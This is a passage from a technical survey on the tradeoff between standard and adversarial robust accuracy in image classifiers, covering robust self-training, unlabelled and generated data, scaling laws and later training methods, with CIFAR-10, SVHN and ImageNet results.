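Both errors of RST are exactly 1/11. For a general second eigenvalue λ₂, they are 1/(1 + λ₂), so a large λ₂, which made the augmented estimator inaccurate, makes RST more accurate.

The theorem compares RST only with θ₀, and RST can be less accurate than the augmented estimator. If the true parameters are (0, 1, 1), the data, the constraints and all three estimators stay the same. The standard estimator then has a standard error of 10 and RST has 9.09, while the augmented estimator still has 2.75. RST has a large error here because it stays close to the standard estimator, which is badly wrong in the direction that most affects standard error.

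The example also shows why a normally trained model should generate the pseudo-labels. If the augmented estimator generated them, RST would return that estimator unchanged, with its standard error of 2.75, because it already satisfies every constraint.

RST also works on the staircase. If the training inputs are 0 to 4, normal training finds a straight line, which gives the correct pseudo-labels at 5 to 9. Robust training on all ten inputs then produces a curve at the right height on every stair, with no need to extrapolate. In 2019 simulations by Raghunathan and colleagues, with noisy outputs and 1,000 unlabelled inputs, RST had about the same standard error as normal training and lower robust error than either normal or adversarial training.

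### Finding the constraints

The constraints cover every perturbation of every possible input, so there may be infinitely many. But each is a linear equation in d parameters, so a finite set of them implies the rest. Raghunathan and colleagues find such a set with a procedure that resembles adversarial training.

1. Start with θ₀ and an empty list of constraints.
2. Search all inputs and their perturbation sets for the difference x′ − x that changes the current estimator's prediction the most.
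3. If no difference changes the prediction, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the constraint that this difference must not change the prediction, solve the RST problem again with the longer list, and go back to step 2.

The training data and the listed constraints already fix the current estimator's prediction along every direction they span. Any difference that still changes the prediction must therefore be linearly independent of them. If the n training inputs are linearly independent, the procedure adds at most d − n constraints. The example needs only one, because every perturbation is a multiple of (1, 1, −1).

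### What the proof requires

The right triangle in the proof exists only if θ* satisfies every constraint, which rules out noise and inconsistent perturbations. If the outputs are noisy, θ* doesn't fit the labelled data exactly, except by chance. If the perturbation set is a ball, the only estimator whose predictions stay the same under every perturbation is zero, which doesn't fit the data. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to regression against an adversary with a fixed radius.

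The proof also assumes that we know Σ, which takes unlimited unlabelled inputs. With a finite number, we can only estimate Σ from them. The same argument then guarantees that RST's average error on those inputs is no higher than θ₀'s, but its error on new inputs could be higher.

### CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images

Carmon and colleagues took their unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures from image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a small, hand-labelled part of this collection, but most of the other pictures show something outside its ten classes. To find suitable ones, they trained a network to recognize the ten classes and an eleventh class for everything else. They removed near-copies of the CIFAR-10 test images and, for each of the ten classes, kept the 50,000 pictures that the network assigned to it most confidently. Many of the pictures selected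 as frogs or deer showed something else.

The pseudo-labels came from a separate network, trained normally on CIFAR-10 alone, with a standard accuracy of 96.0%. The table shows the results that Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) give for methods using all 500,000 images, with attacks at radius 8/255.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
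| Robust consistency training | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| RST with PGD training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| RST with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding the images to PGD training raised standard accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. For TRADES, the gains were 5.7 and 7.7 points. Carmon and colleagues attributed part of the improvement to reduced overfitting. The robust accuracy of their TRADES networks on test images began to fall late in training without the extra images, but not with them.

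The first two rows each leave out one part of RST. Standard self-training uses the pseudo-labels but no perturbations, and the resulting network has no defence against them. Robust consistency training penalizes changes in the network's predictions when unlabelled images are perturbed, but it doesn't use pseudo-labels. Its standard accuracy is slightly lower than that of TRADES trained without the extra images. Carmon and colleagues suggest that the network's own predictions on ordinary images are never accurate enough to guide its training, whereas the pseudo-labels in RST come from a more accurate network.

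### The loss that remains

Standard self-training is the fair baseline for RST because it uses the same images and pseudo-labels. Comparing RST only with normal training on the 50,000 labelled images would be misleading, since extra images can help any method. RST is less accurate than standard self-training by 4.6 points with PGD training and 6.7 points with TRADES. Without extra images, the corresponding losses were 7.9 and 11.2 points, so the unlabelled images removed about 40% of the loss in both cases.

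Neither part of Theorem 2 holds for these networks. The network trained by RST with PGD is 4.2 points less accurate than the network that made its pseudo-labels, and its robust accuracy is 33 points below its standard accuracy. Network size may be part of the reason, since when Uesato and colleagues trained on their largest image sets, robust accuracy was low even on the training data, and deeper networks did better.

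The loss can disappear at a smaller radius. Carmon and colleagues also tested RST on SVHN, which has a core training set of about 73,000 house numbers and 531,000 easier extra images. They removed the labels from the extra images and trained at a radius of 4/255.

| Training data | Standard accuracy, normal training | Standard accuracy, robust training | Robust accuracy, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
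| Core set only | 96.6% | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| Core set and pseudo-labelled extra images | 97.1% | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| Core set and extra images with true labels | 98.2% | 97.5% | 86.4% |

With the pseudo-labelled images, robust training does not lower standard accuracy relative to normal training. With true labels, it lowers standard accuracy by 0.7 points, because normal training gains more from the correct labels than robust training does. Robust accuracy is almost the same with pseudo-labels as with true labels, so nearly all of the gain in robust accuracy comes from the inputs rather than the labels.

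On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues also applied RST at very small radii, using PGD training and the narrower WRN-40-2 network. The normally trained network had a standard accuracy of 94.63%.

| Radius | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Standard accuracy, RST | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, RST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.15% | 95.58% | 85.59% | 88.74% |
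| 2/255 | 92.69% | 95.15% | 77.87% | 83.50% |

RST is more accurate than normal training at both radii. The paper reports no accuracy for standard self-training of this narrower network, so some of the advantage may come from training on more images.

They then reduced the number of labelled images to as few as 5,000. RST still had lower standard error than normal training at every size, and its advantage over adversarial training was about three times as large with few labels as with the full set. This comparison favours RST somewhat, because the network that selected the 500,000 images had been trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels.

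For rotations and shifts, adversarial training had already slightly raised standard accuracy, and RST raised it further, even though it pulls the model towards a normally trained one. With worst-of-10 training, standard accuracy rose from 95.0% to 95.8% and robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%. With a single random transformation, standard accuracy rose from 95.1% to 95.8% and robust accuracy from 67.7% to 70.9%.

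### Stronger attacks and certified accuracy

The robust accuracies at 8/255 slightly overstate RST's lead over TRADES. The 63.1% for RST with TRADES matches what Carmon and colleagues measured with two weaker attacks, while the 55.4% for TRADES alone matches what they measured with their own, better-tuned attack. RST with TRADES scores 62.5% against the better-tuned attack, so its lead is 7.1 points, not 7.7.

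Extra images helped less against a stronger attack called MultiTargeted. Uesato and colleagues compared TRADES with their own method, which was trained with 200,000 extra images from Tiny Images, using the same type of network. Against a 20-step gradient attack, robust accuracy rose from 57.11% with TRADES to 62.18% with their method. Against MultiTargeted, it rose only from 52.58% to 53.35%. With a network three times as deep, their method reached 56.30% against MultiTargeted and a standard accuracy of 86.46%.

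Carmon and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by proving a minimum level of robustness. They used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label the network gives most often. If that label is more common than the others by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no small perturbation can change the result. The 500,000 images raised guaranteed accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%, and standard accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. No future attack can lower either guaranteed accuracy, so at least some of the gain in robustness is real.

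### How good the pseudo-labels have to be

Pseudo-labels can improve robust accuracy even when many of them are wrong. Uesato and colleagues trained on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 16,000 pseudo-labelled ones, and replaced some of the pseudo-labels with random wrong classes. Robust accuracy hardly changed until more than 20% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. With half of them wrong, it was less than 10 points lower, and still 8 points higher than without the extra images. Errors from a poorly trained network, which tend to follow a pattern, lowered robust accuracy only slightly more than random errors did.

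Their explanation is that the network uses the unlabelled images mainly to learn to keep its prediction stable around each image, and it can learn this nearly as well from a wrongly labelled image as from a correctly labelled one. Standard accuracy is more sensitive to wrong labels. When they trained networks normally on pseudo-labels from weaker and weaker models, each extra percentage point of wrong labels lowered standard accuracy by about 0.8 points. In the regression theorem, too, the bound on standard error is only as good as the estimator that makes the pseudo-labels.

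Unlabelled images can replace most labelled ones with little loss of robust accuracy. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 32,000 unlabelled ones, Uesato and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 54.1%, compared with 32.5% from the labelled images alone and 55.5% when every image had its true label. The unlabelled images therefore gave about 94% of the improvement they would have given with labels. (Uesato and colleagues report 97.6%, but that is the ratio of 54.1 to 55.5, which includes accuracy the network had without the extra images.) With 8,000 labels and their unlabelled images, Carmon and colleagues matched the robust accuracy that TRADES reached with all 50,000 labels.

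### Unlabelled data from the wrong distribution

RST learns from the unlabelled inputs which directions matter for prediction, so it can increase standard error if those inputs come from a different population. In the three-parameter example, if the unlabelled inputs have covariance diag(10, 1, 1) instead of diag(1, 10, 1), RST returns (1/11, 10/11, 1). Its standard error on the real population is then 9.09, about nine times the standard estimator's error of 1, even though every constraint is correct.

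Milder versions of this problem occur with images. When Uesato and colleagues replaced their 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images with Tiny Images, robust accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6%, which was still far better than using no unlabelled images. Adding more images can also reduce accuracy if they are less relevant. Increasing the number of best-matching Tiny Images from 200,000 to 500,000 lowered their network's standard accuracy from 85.85% to 78.34%, and its robust accuracy against the MultiTargeted attack from 53.35% to 48.99%. Carmon and colleagues did not have this problem with 500,000 images. The two groups used different image selection methods, networks and training losses, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

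Carmon and colleagues studied the effect of relevance by mixing random Tiny Images into their unlabelled set. Adversarial RST did about as well with 80% relevant images as with the original set, and still improved noticeably with 50%. Completely irrelevant images gave almost no benefit but did no harm. For the two normal distributions, they proved that if only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs is relevant, the total number required grows by a factor of 1/α², so RST needs four times as many inputs when half are relevant.

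The benefit also levels off. In the experiments, 100,000 unlabelled images gave roughly half the gain of 500,000. Larger sets were hard to test because the remaining Tiny Images resembled CIFAR-10 less and less.

In 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that the collection's categories included racist and misogynistic slurs and that some of its images were offensive. Its creators at MIT and New York University withdrew it and asked researchers to delete their copies. Anyone repeating these experiments from scratch now needs another source of matching images, and many researchers have since used artificially generated ones.

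### Later theory on when unlabelled data help

The proofs above cover linear regression and normal distributions. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, gave more general conditions under which a classifier becomes more accurate than the pseudo-labels it is trained on. The classifier is trained to match the pseudo-labels as closely as possible while giving neighbouring inputs the same answer. Any small group of inputs from one class must have many neighbours outside the group, and inputs from different classes must rarely be neighbours. Mislabelled inputs then have many correctly labelled neighbours, so training the classifier to give neighbours the same answer corrects the errors.

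In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) proved, without assuming anything about how the inputs are distributed, that unlabelled inputs can make the number of labels needed for robust learning arbitrarily smaller when some classifier in the model class has no robust error. The learner still needs about as many inputs in total as a fully supervised method. Without an attacker, unlabelled inputs don't reduce the number of labels comparably in the worst case.

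## 2020 to 2026: Other ways to recover accuracy

Robust self-training needs suitable unlabelled images, and the main source of these for CIFAR-10 was Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew. Researchers turned to images from generative models trained on CIFAR-10 itself, and these have recovered more accuracy than any other remedy. Others kept the same data and changed the training objective or the model, but the gains are smaller or harder to trust.

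Many of the results appear on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. If a specially designed attack lowers a defence's robust accuracy further, RobustBench lists that figure too. One defence's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the testers used adversarial images made for a related network. Below, a pair such as 93.25/70.69 gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. Unless stated otherwise, the pairs are for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

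### Generated images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a new image in a series of small steps. In 2021, Sven Gowal, Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues added images generated this way to adversarial training in two papers. With one million generated images, the WRN-28-10 network reached 87.33% accuracy on ordinary images and 60.73% on adversarial ones. With 100 million, it reached 87.50% and 63.38%.

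In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues kept nearly the same training procedure but used a newer diffusion model. Training with one million of its images gave 91.43% standard accuracy and 63.96% robust accuracy. The standard accuracy was about four points higher than with the older model's images. They then varied the number of generated images while keeping the network and the number of training steps fixed.

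| Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% |

Without generated images, the network also overfits, and its robust accuracy falls from a peak of 54.37% about a quarter of the way through training to 45.29% at the end. With a million generated images, this decline disappears. Beyond a million, training ends before the network has learned everything in the data, and longer training or a larger network helps more than additional images. With 20 million images and six times as many passes, WRN-28-10 reached 92.44/67.31. The much larger WRN-70-16 reached 93.25/70.69 with 50 million images.

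These images help even though the diffusion model learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training photographs and so can't add information about the world that those photographs lack. The model has a different inductive bias from the classifier's, and it better approximates what other photographs of the same classes look like. Training on its images therefore makes the classifier less dependent on its own inductive bias where the data has gaps. This fits Raghunathan and colleagues' account, in which adversarial training reduces accuracy because of how the trained model extends its predictions beyond the data.

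The guess has to be good, though. When Wang, Pang and colleagues ran the diffusion model for 5 steps instead of 20, the images were further from real ones by a standard statistical measure, and the result fell from 91.12/63.35 to 88.92/57.78. The result also fell, to 89.76/62.45, when they generated the images first and labelled them afterwards instead of specifying each image's class in advance.

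Under any explanation of the tradeoff, more data should lower error, so these gains alone don't favour one. The accuracy gap between adversarial and normal training is more informative. RobustBench lists a normally trained WRN-28-10 with a standard accuracy of 94.78% and no extra data. Even if generated images made that network perfect, it would gain only 5.2 points. The adversarially trained WRN-28-10 gained 6.7 points in the table and 7.9 with longer training, so the gap must have narrowed by at least 1.5 points in the first case and 2.7 in the second. The true narrowing is probably larger, since 500,000 extra photographs raised the accuracy of normal training by only about a point in the experiments on robust self-training. A conflict built into the distribution can't explain the part of the gap that more data closes.

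### A robustness weight that stops paying

In Zhang and colleagues' original experiments, a higher weight on the robustness term of the TRADES loss lowered standard accuracy and raised robust accuracy. With more data, raising the weight gains less robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy lost, and eventually gains none. The last row of the table comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 paper in which Wu, Song and colleagues trained transformers with Wang, Pang and colleagues' generated images.

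| Generated images | Network | Weight 2 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mid-sized convolutional network | 85.22/48.22 | 81.72/50.64 |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 92.46/62.32 | 91.12/63.35 |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 transformer | 95.21/71.22 | 93.39/70.98 |

The first row uses a weaker attack than the other two, and the networks differ, so only the changes within a row are comparable. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 raises robust accuracy by 2.4 points in the first row and 1.0 in the second, but not at all in the third, where it still lowers standard accuracy by 1.8 points. Much of the tradeoff that looked unavoidable in 2019 therefore came from small training sets and the networks trained on them.

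Transformers depend on the generated images even more than convolutional networks do, because their design includes fewer assumptions about the structure of images. Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2 had a standard accuracy of 77.2% and a robust accuracy of 56.9% against 40-step PGD when trained only on CIFAR-10's photographs. Training it only on generated images raised these figures to 94.4% and 73.6%, and adding the real photographs made almost no difference.

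### Scaling laws and a ceiling

If more images and larger networks keep helping, how far can they go? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted the results with a formula of the kind used for language models:

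loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E remains no matter how large the network and dataset become. B and E are lower when the generated images are closer to real ones.

The formula implied that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with less than a third as many parameters as Wang, Pang and colleagues' best one, using the same amount of computation, and got 93.11/71.59 instead of 93.25/70.69. Their largest run used 300 million different generated images and reached 93.68/73.71.

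It also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for their best network. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude deserves little confidence by itself, and the formula covers only one family of convolutional networks. Wu and colleagues have since passed 73.71% by changing the architecture. Their larger transformer, ViT-L/2, reached 95.76/74.97 after 10,000 passes.

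### Images that the attack really changes

Bartoldson and colleagues had a second reason to expect a ceiling. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images, and three members of their team classified those images correctly about 64% of the time on average. The same three people did much better on the unaltered versions, so the attack had made the images harder for people too.

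The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because a picture of a horse had come to look like something else. The rest no longer showed any clear object. If people recognized all the images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the ceiling in the formula.

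This is direct evidence that an attack at 8/255 isn't always consistent. The photographs Yang and colleagues measured are far apart, but an image that people assign to another class can still lie within 8/255 of one of them.

The effect on standard accuracy is less clear. Invalid images limit robust accuracy because no sensible classifier would give them their original labels, but a classifier can still label the unaltered photographs correctly. Adversarial training, however, uses the original label for both, and Bartoldson and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also produce invalid images. If so, some training labels are wrong, which can lower standard accuracy, though Bartoldson and colleagues didn't measure by how much.

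The estimate of 7.3% is also rough. Only three researchers judged the CIFAR-10 images, which are tiny, and some were hard to recognize even before the attack. The attacks targeted a robust network, and other experiments have found that such attacks fool people more often than attacks on normal networks.

### Borrowing features instead of images

A diffusion model can also help without generating a single training image. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use its internal features, the numbers that its middle layers compute while it removes noise. For each training photograph:

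1. The attack produces an altered copy, as usual, and the classifier computes its own features for that copy.
2. A frozen diffusion model receives the unaltered photograph with a little noise added, along with its label, and computes its features.
3. A small extra network translates the classifier's features into the diffusion model's format.
4. Training adds a reward for making the two sets of features point in the same direction.

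After training, the diffusion model and the extra network are no longer needed, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

With no generated images, guidance from the diffusion model raised WRN-34-10's standard accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and its robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. The gain in standard accuracy required no new photographs or labels, so it is some of the clearest evidence that the 50,000 original images support a better robust classifier than adversarial training usually finds. But when Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy in one comparison was slightly lower than with no guidance.

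They describe features and generated images as complementary, but the gains partly overlap. The features add 4.6 points of standard accuracy without generated images, and still add 1.2 with one million and 0.7 with 20 million. One would expect this overlap if both pass on much of the same knowledge from the diffusion model to the classifier.

### Changing what counts as robust

Some researchers place the fault in the definition of robust error. The usual definition compares the prediction for an altered input x′ with the correct answer for the original x. If the alteration changes the correct answer, the definition penalizes a model for being right. In 2022, Tianyu Pang and colleagues proposed comparing it with the correct answer for x′ instead:

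E[ max over x′ in T(x) of D( P(y | x′), f_θ(x′) ) ]

Here D measures the distance between two sets of class probabilities. A model that gives the true probabilities everywhere has zero error under this definition for any perturbation set, so robustness and accuracy no longer conflict in the population. In the earlier example of linear regression with noisy outputs and an adversary with a fixed radius, the most robust predictor under the usual definition was about 0.52θ*. Under the new definition, the error at an altered input is (x + δ)ᵀ(θ − θ*), which is zero for every δ when θ = θ*.

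Nobody knows the correct probabilities for an altered photograph, so in practice training uses the original label, and the main change is a loss based on squared distance instead of the KL divergence. RobustBench lists a WRN-28-10 trained this way with one million generated images at 88.61% standard and 61.04% robust accuracy, compared with 87.33% and 60.73% for Rebuffi and colleagues. On WRN-70-16, the method gained half a point of standard accuracy and lost nearly a point of robust accuracy. Because the training never uses the corrected labels, these results provide little evidence about whether the definition was at fault.

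### Softening the demands near the boundary

Another group of methods keeps the definition but relaxes the training requirement where it is hardest to meet. Interpolated adversarial training, from 2019, trains on blends of two photographs, labelled with the same blend of their classes, using both ordinary and attacked images. This makes the classifier change its predictions gradually between examples. In Raghunathan and colleagues' 2020 comparison, it reached 93.6% standard accuracy and 45.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for PGD training. However, those robust accuracies were measured with weaker attacks than AutoAttack.

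Rahul Rade and Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli argued that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from the training images than robustness requires. For each photograph, their helper-based training adds an example that is moved twice as far as the attack moved the original. The added example gets the label that a normally trained network assigns to the attacked photograph, which stops the original class from spreading too far in that direction. For a WRN-28-10 trained with one million generated images, RobustBench lists 88.16% accuracy on ordinary images and 60.97% under attack, each less than a percentage point above Rebuffi and colleagues.

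Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested how much the images near the boundary matter for robustness. They selected training images that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual radius. Weakening or removing the perturbations of these images left the final robust accuracy almost unchanged, while doing the same to the other images reduced it severely. Full-strength perturbations near the boundary therefore add almost no robustness, though they lower standard accuracy.

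The method uses a small fixed perturbation for these images and adds a second term to the loss. The trainer makes two variants of each photograph, for example by cropping it differently, and attacks both. The second term pushes the prediction for a blend of the two attacked variants to match the same blend of the predictions for the unattacked ones. This is meant to let the network's internal response change smoothly with the image, as long as the final label stays the same.

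On ResNet-18, a small network, this raised PGD training from 82.92% standard and 46.74% robust accuracy to 83.69% and 47.94%. On WRN-28-10, standard accuracy barely moved and robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The same paper lists RPAT, a related method from ICCV 2025, at 82.27% standard and 50.75% robust accuracy on a similar small network, almost identical to the 82.09% and 50.72% of the method that preceded it. Gains of about a point on both measures show that the older methods hadn't reached a fundamental limit. Every explanation of the tradeoff allows for such gains, so they give little reason to prefer one explanation over another.

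### Two large gains that are hard to trust

Two other methods reportedly bring much bigger improvements without extra data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the first in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*. They attacked networks trained by four methods and found that more than 80% of the test images fooled either all four networks or none. They concluded that requiring the same label for an image and its attacked copy is too strict.

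This method gives every class a dummy twin, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. In training, the label for an ordinary horse image puts most of its weight on "horse" and the rest on "dummy horse", while the label for an attacked horse image does the reverse. At test time, either answer counts as "horse", so the network can separate ordinary from attacked images without getting the final answer wrong. With ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 82.92% to 88.81% on ordinary images and from 46.74% to 58.61% on attacked ones.

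The weak point is how the attack treats the twins. An attack that only tries to lower the score for "horse" may push the image into "dummy horse", which still counts as correct. A fair test needs an attack that lowers both scores together. The merging step lies outside the network, so an ordinary gradient attack doesn't account for it. The paper presents this as a further obstacle for attackers, but tests of robustness normally assume that the attacker knows the whole defence. The gain also varies a lot. With TRADES as the starting point, the method lowered standard accuracy by 1.9 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.6.

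Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, combine two gradients during training, one from the loss on ordinary images (g_c) and one from the loss on attacked images (g_a). Averaging them works badly when they point in opposing directions, because they partly cancel. Xue and colleagues instead set a target γ for the cosine of the angle between the update and g_c. If the cosine between g_a and g_c is below γ, they add just enough g_c to g_a to reach the target, and if it is above γ, they use g_c alone.

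For two gradients of length 1 and γ = 0.8, the rule works as follows:

| Cosine between g_a and g_c | Update |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | g_c |
| 0 | g_a + 1.33 g_c |
| −0.6 | g_a + 1.67 g_c |

The more the two gradients conflict, the more weight ordinary images receive. On ResNet-18, standard accuracy rose from 82.39% with simple averaging to 86.59%. Robust accuracy against AutoPGD, an improved version of PGD, rose from 39.96% to 63.01%.

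The robust figure is probably too high. When Xue and colleagues quadrupled the radius to 32/255, accuracy against ordinary PGD fell only from 74% to 70%. A radius that large should do far more damage, so PGD was probably failing to find adversarial images that exist. The most robust ResNet-18 on RobustBench learned from 100 million generated images and scores 87.35% on ordinary images and 58.50% under attack. The dummy-class network would match it, and the conflict-aware network would beat its robust accuracy by more than four points, both using only CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs. That is possible, but it would be convincing only if the results held up against attacks designed for these two defences.

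### Changing the model

Ordinary and attacked images produce different signals inside a network. Most image networks contain batch normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer using their average and spread over the current batch of images. If a batch mixes both kinds, the rescaling suits neither. AdvProp, which Cihang Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps a separate set of normalization layers for each kind and shares all the other weights. At test time it uses only the set for ordinary images.

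Training on adversarial examples this way raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. So perturbed images carry useful information, as the argument about true information in the first section suggested, and a network can benefit from it if it can process perturbed and ordinary images differently. But at test time, AdvProp uses the version of the network tuned for ordinary images. It mostly avoids the tradeoff rather than solving it, because it aims to improve accuracy and doesn't try to make the network resist attacks.

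A different approach runs two networks, one normal and one robust, and mixes their class probabilities:

(1 − α) · p_normal(x) + α · p_robust(x)

An attacker can easily make the normal network put all its probability on a wrong class. The mixture still picks the true class if the robust network's probability for that class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − α)/α. This margin is 0.67 for α = 0.6 and 0.33 for α = 0.75. On ordinary images, the normal network is usually confident and right, and it can determine the mixture's answer when the robust network has low confidence. Mixing therefore works well when the robust network is much more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

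One such method, adaptive smoothing, trains a small third network to choose α for each input. Another, MixedNUTS, rescales the robust network's outputs to widen the difference in confidence and needs no further training. On RobustBench, adaptive smoothing scores 95.23% standard and 68.06% robust accuracy, and MixedNUTS scores 95.19% and 69.71%. Single WRN-70-16 networks trained on 50 million generated images score about 93.3% and 71%. Mixing therefore gains almost two points of standard accuracy and loses one to three points of robust accuracy, a better tradeoff than most training methods offer. Part of the gain, however, comes from outside data used to train the normal network.

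### How much of the gap is left

The table shows how CIFAR-10 results have improved. RobustBench retested Mądry and colleagues' method with AutoAttack, so its figures differ slightly from the originals.

| Network | Extra training material | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained WRN-28-10 | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
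| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Huang and colleagues, ViT-B/2 | 50 million generated images, diffusion features | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated images | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The best robust network is now a percentage point more accurate on ordinary images than the normally trained one in the first row. This doesn't mean that the tradeoff has gone, because the normal network is smaller and was trained for far less time, without generated images. The right comparison would be a ViT-L/2 trained normally on the same 50 million images, but RobustBench has no such entry.

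The remaining gap is at most 4.2 points, because a normally trained network can't exceed 100%. Standard self-training with 500,000 extra photographs reached 96.4% in Raghunathan and colleagues' comparison. If a larger transformer with more images did no worse, the gap would be at least 0.6 points. In the same comparison, PGD training without extra data lost 7.9 points and TRADES lost 11.2. Even if the remaining gap is the full 4.2 points, nearly half of the PGD loss and more than 60% of the TRADES loss have been recovered, though larger networks and longer training contributed to this along with the additional data.

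The best network's robust accuracy is still 21 points below its standard accuracy. If Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate carries over to that network, about 7 of those points come from images that no longer match their labels.

The gap is wider on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues started from DINOv3 networks, which had learned general features from a huge collection of unlabelled images, and trained them adversarially at radius 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 radius.

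| Training | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 71.91/49.40 | 73.75/51.62 |
| With 4 million generated images | 74.40/54.34 | 74.67/54.88 |
| With generated images and diffusion features | 76.30/56.42 | 76.86/55.53 |

At least one earlier ImageNet model was more robust, with a robust accuracy of 59.6%. ConvNeXt-B has a reported standard accuracy of 83.8% after normal training on ImageNet alone. The best robust ConvNeXt-B in the table is 7.5 points below that, even though it started from DINOv3. The gap would probably be larger in a comparison with a DINOv3 network fine-tuned normally.

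Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are closely related breeds or species, so small perturbations are more likely to push an image into the wrong class. ImageNet networks also have far less data per class, since four million generated images amount to 4,000 per class, while the best CIFAR-10 networks had 5 million. If limited data cause most of the loss, ImageNet networks should recover much more accuracy as the number of images per class grows.
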